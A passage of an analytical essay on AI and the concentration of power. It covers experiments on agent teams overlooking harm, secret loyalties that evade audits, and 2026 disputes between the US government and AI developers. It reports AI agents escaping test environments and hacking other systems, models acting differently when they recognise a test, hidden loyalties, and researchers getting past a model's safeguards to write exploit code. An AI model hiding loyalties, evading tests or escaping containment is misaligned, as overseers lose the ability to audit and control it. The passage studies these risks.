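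With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. When the job was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave just by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different job.

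The agents in a team kept to their own parts of the work. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they discovered it. Together these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the gap in the news task less well. Reviewing one another's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent the safety requirements in writing.

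Nobody had told these agents to harm patients, and the experiments covered only Claude models. But a government could divide up surveillance in the same way, so that one agent matches photographs, another sorts addresses and a third schedules police visits. Whoever sets up the team also decides whether any agent is responsible for the team's overall effect, and someone planning a power grab would have good reason not to assign that responsibility. Human officials also often see only their part of a job, but they can learn its purpose from colleagues or the news, while AI agents may know only what their organisers show them.

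### From the laboratory to ministries and armies

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small AI models with secret loyalties and found that tests of the models' answers usually failed to reveal those loyalties. A ministry that could only question a model might also miss a secret loyalty, so it would need to know how the developer had trained the model.

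The obedience results probably apply best to ministries, because much of their work consists of the documents, databases and code that these experiments used. A ministry might meet even less resistance than the researchers did. If one model refuses, officials can reword the request, try another supplier, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer can't cut them off. A leader who would otherwise need many people to agree may need only one sufficiently capable model that does. Refusals by Claude and GPT would therefore give limited protection if a model as compliant as DeepSeek's could do the same work.

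Tests of public models also can't show what insiders could do. Hall points out that the head of an AI company might be able to change a model at will, and no conversation with the public version would reveal this. Armed forces may likewise use versions that researchers can't test and that have different instructions.

Applying these experiments to armies is a much larger step, because no model in them controlled weapons or was told to fire on a crowd. An army could hold exercises in which commanders give its machines illegal orders, but Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Even a reliable result would apply only to the version tested, and whoever controlled the software could replace that version the next day.

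## Government and company conflicts over AI in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, the US government threatened to cut Anthropic off from all federal business unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use its models. Over the following months, officials held back two companies' new models, while employees, states and private customers tried to restrain the developers. Such conflicts show that people think control of AI is worth fighting for. They are evidence of a self-reinforcing loop only if the winner of one conflict uses what it gained to win the next more easily.

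### Anthropic and the Department of War

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use of Anthropic's Claude models ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

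That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security, although the second treated it as essential.

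Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On this view, the company was the one converting economic power into military power, and voters can't remove Amodei. Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, also argued that a hostile supplier might disable or alter Claude during a war. This second argument did badly in court because Anthropic showed that it can't reach or change a model once the military has it. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

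Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. The California case covered one designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

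A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the other case on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

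The courts therefore put some limit on the government's use of its buying power to punish a critic. But Lin's final ruling came six months after the threats. In April the appeals court had refused to pause the designation, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had enough other revenue to wait, but a company that depended on military contracts might have given in before any judge ruled.

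A sceptic could fairly describe much of this as a customer changing suppliers after a quarrel over terms. Lin herself accepted that the department may choose whichever AI company it likes. Competition made the choice easier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Having several suppliers can protect a government from depending on one company, but it also makes each company less able to refuse the government's terms. The record doesn't show the department using AI it obtained this way to gain power over anyone else.

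### Who decides when a model is released

While the lawsuits continued, the government took more interest in unreleased models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns.

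Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other selected partners receive them. It also states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality,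 so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If that's right, banning Fable 5 alone did little for security, although officials may have had other, unpublished evidence.

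Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI also limited a release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House had asked the company to give its new GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government approved, the first such request before an American model's launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, three days after release | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
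| Legal basis | Export controls, in an unpublished order | None given, since it was a request |
| First to get access | Approved US organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days from the preview to the planned public release |
| What ended it | New safeguards and promises of cooperation | More government testing and meetings |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this for chip sales to particular buyers in China, but a ban on access for every foreigner was new. Because the order was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the same rule would apply to Anthropic's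 competitors.

To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government longer access to powerful models before release, and staff and computing power for testing them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Public access returned on 1 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

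The White House and OpenAI disagreed about whether the government was controlling access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted this limit as a short-term step but objected to making it standard. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release a model. That is legally correct under the June order, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse the government.

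Of these conflicts, this one comes closest to a compounding advantage. The government needed a legal order to restrict Anthropic's models, but 13 days later it only had to ask OpenAI to restrict its own. Anthropic's promises also gave officials earlier knowledge of its next models. But the order may not have affected OpenAI's decision to agree, because OpenAI was already working with the administration on testing and thought cooperation was the fastest way to a wider release.

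The delays could also have affected competition. A company's public lead over its rivals has typically lasted about seven weeks, so an 18-day delay could use up more than a third of it. By choosing which company to delay, an official could cost that company much of what it hoped to earn from a lead. Critics suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic because of the military dispute. Kahn reported that others thought Anthropic had invited the ban by repeatedly advertising how dangerous its models could be.

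Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero, was more worried about what the government could do with the models it withheld. During the ban, the administration had access to Mythos, while the public could use neither Mythos nor Fable. Wright called this a power grab, because a president could use the best AI for repression while keeping it from opponents. But he found no evidence that Trump had used Mythos for political gain at home. He also thought the ban might have been justified, since Fable could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. He wanted Congress to set the rules for such decisions.

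Congress played little part in either delay. The companies and officials settled them through private negotiation, which restored public access to the models but did not establish a clear rule. Both restrictions ended within weeks, and the government kept neither model for itself, which could be cited as evidence that power is not concentrating. The precedent may still matter more than the delays, especially if a future model gives its holder a much larger advantage.

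### A voluntary accord and a proposed law

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

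The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping the accord.

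No deadline had passed by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the accord works. The companies choose their own auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls would help against an AI system acting on its own, but much less against a chief executive or president using an obedient one.

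Anthropic signed four days after losing in the appeals court. Emil Michael, who had called the company hostile in March, is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the dates. It may be a good sign that the two sides could still negotiate. But companies that must deal with the same few officials over safety, contracts and model releases may hesitate to challenge them on any one of these.

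Amodei wanted the government to have more formal authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the leading companies. The law would let the government block dangerous training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. The plan fits Anthropic's position in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

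Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge earlier, when he accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that suited it. The charge is plausible, because safety tests costing $100 million a year would hardly matter to a company earning $17 billion a quarter but would use up a fifth of a newcomer's $500 million. If Anthropic used its influence to obtain a law requiring such tests, that would fit Zingales's "Medici vicious circle".

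The proposed wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give competitors two or three months to catch up. Most public leads have been shorter than that. Amodei's plan could still favour large companies if the law set its threshold low enough that smaller developers also had to run the expensive tests. Congress has not passed the plan, so nobody can yet show that Anthropic has achieved regulatory capture.

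Regulatory capture can also happen when a company or adviser prevents a rule. If Sacks's objections led Trump to drop the stricter draft in May, one person with access to the president had more effect on the policy than most members of Congress. Sacks may have been right about the draft, but the public had no chance to hear the argument before the president decided.

### Elon Musk and Grok

A company's owner can also influence politics through what its AI tells people. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network he owns. In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times traced how Grok's political answers changed after Musk complained about them.

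In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version answered that the biggest threat was low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. The Times then asked different versions of Grok the same political questions and found that by 11 July, changes to the instructions xAI gave Grok had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

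Musk didn't need anyone outside his company to agree, so this is a clear case of an owner using economic power to control information. But the control was clumsy. A few days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok soon praised Hitler. After a public outcry, the company removed that instruction and apologised. Less than a week after those posts, the Department of Defense announced that xAI was one of four companies, including Anthropic, to receive agreements worth up to $200 million each.

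The contract doesn't show that Grok's politics helped Musk, since three competitors received the same terms. The Times didn't measure whether the new answers changed anyone's mind, and the experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot suggests that any effect would have been small. The change was easy to find because Musk announced it and xAI published many of Grok's instructions. A change that an owner made through training and didn't disclose would be much harder to detect.

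### States, customers and European regulators

American states have sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

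California sued OpenAI separately on 16 November over the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). These lawsuits are about injury and security, so a win for the plaintiffs would not directly reduce OpenAI's political influence. But they can force a company to hand over internal documents and explain its decisions under oath. They also show why the division of power in the United States matters, since a company on good terms with the White House still has to answer to state attorneys general.

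Such cases often take years, and a rich company can treat a settlement as an ordinary business expense. By the time a court decided whether OpenAI's July 2026 safeguards were adequate, the company would have replaced the models involved many times. A judge can act faster with a temporary order, but only if the state shows that waiting would cause serious harm.

Chatbot subscribers have also sued. On 18 September, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They cited the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence. Amodei had called for one that month, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed him.

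Antitrust law is one of the main protections against a few companies acting as one. If competitors could agree to release weaker products in the name of safety, they could keep prices high and shut out anyone who didn't join. But the same law could discourage agreements that really would make AI safer. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for a new rule, so the subscribers will probably need to show that the companies agreed on something beyond supporting the same policy. Even if the suit fails, it may make executives more careful about what they arrange in private.

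European regulators can go further than those in Washington. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and losing access to European customers could cost it far more.

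The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers those tests, so the first cases may decide how much the Commission can do about models that companies use only internally. Neither company can settle that question by negotiating with the White House, and it matters for concentrated power because a model nobody else can use might give its developer the largest advantage.

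### Employees who object

AI companies still need employees to build their models, which gives them some influence over the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Within two months, the heads of four leading developers had publicly supported slowing down. The letter may have encouraged them, but Amodei had his own reasons, and all four had just seen what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

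So far the employees have influenced their leaders' statements more than the law. The September accord did not set a pace for AI development. The employees who signed the letter did not threaten to stop work, which would have put more pressure on their employers. Such a threat would put less pressure on employers as AI does more of the research, so employees who want binding limits have a reason to seek them early.

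OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to judge this check from outside. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

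The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

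Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control information that could help someone steal a model or attack its computers, and safety researchers can break reasonable rules. But OpenAI decides which information is sensitive, investigates suspected leaks and chooses the punishment. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they may say less even if nobody intends to silence them.

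The researchers were able to tell the press about the dispute, which is some evidence that the check still works. A better test would be whether OpenAI's remaining staff keep giving outside evaluators bad news, especially once the auditors it has promised to hire start asking for it.
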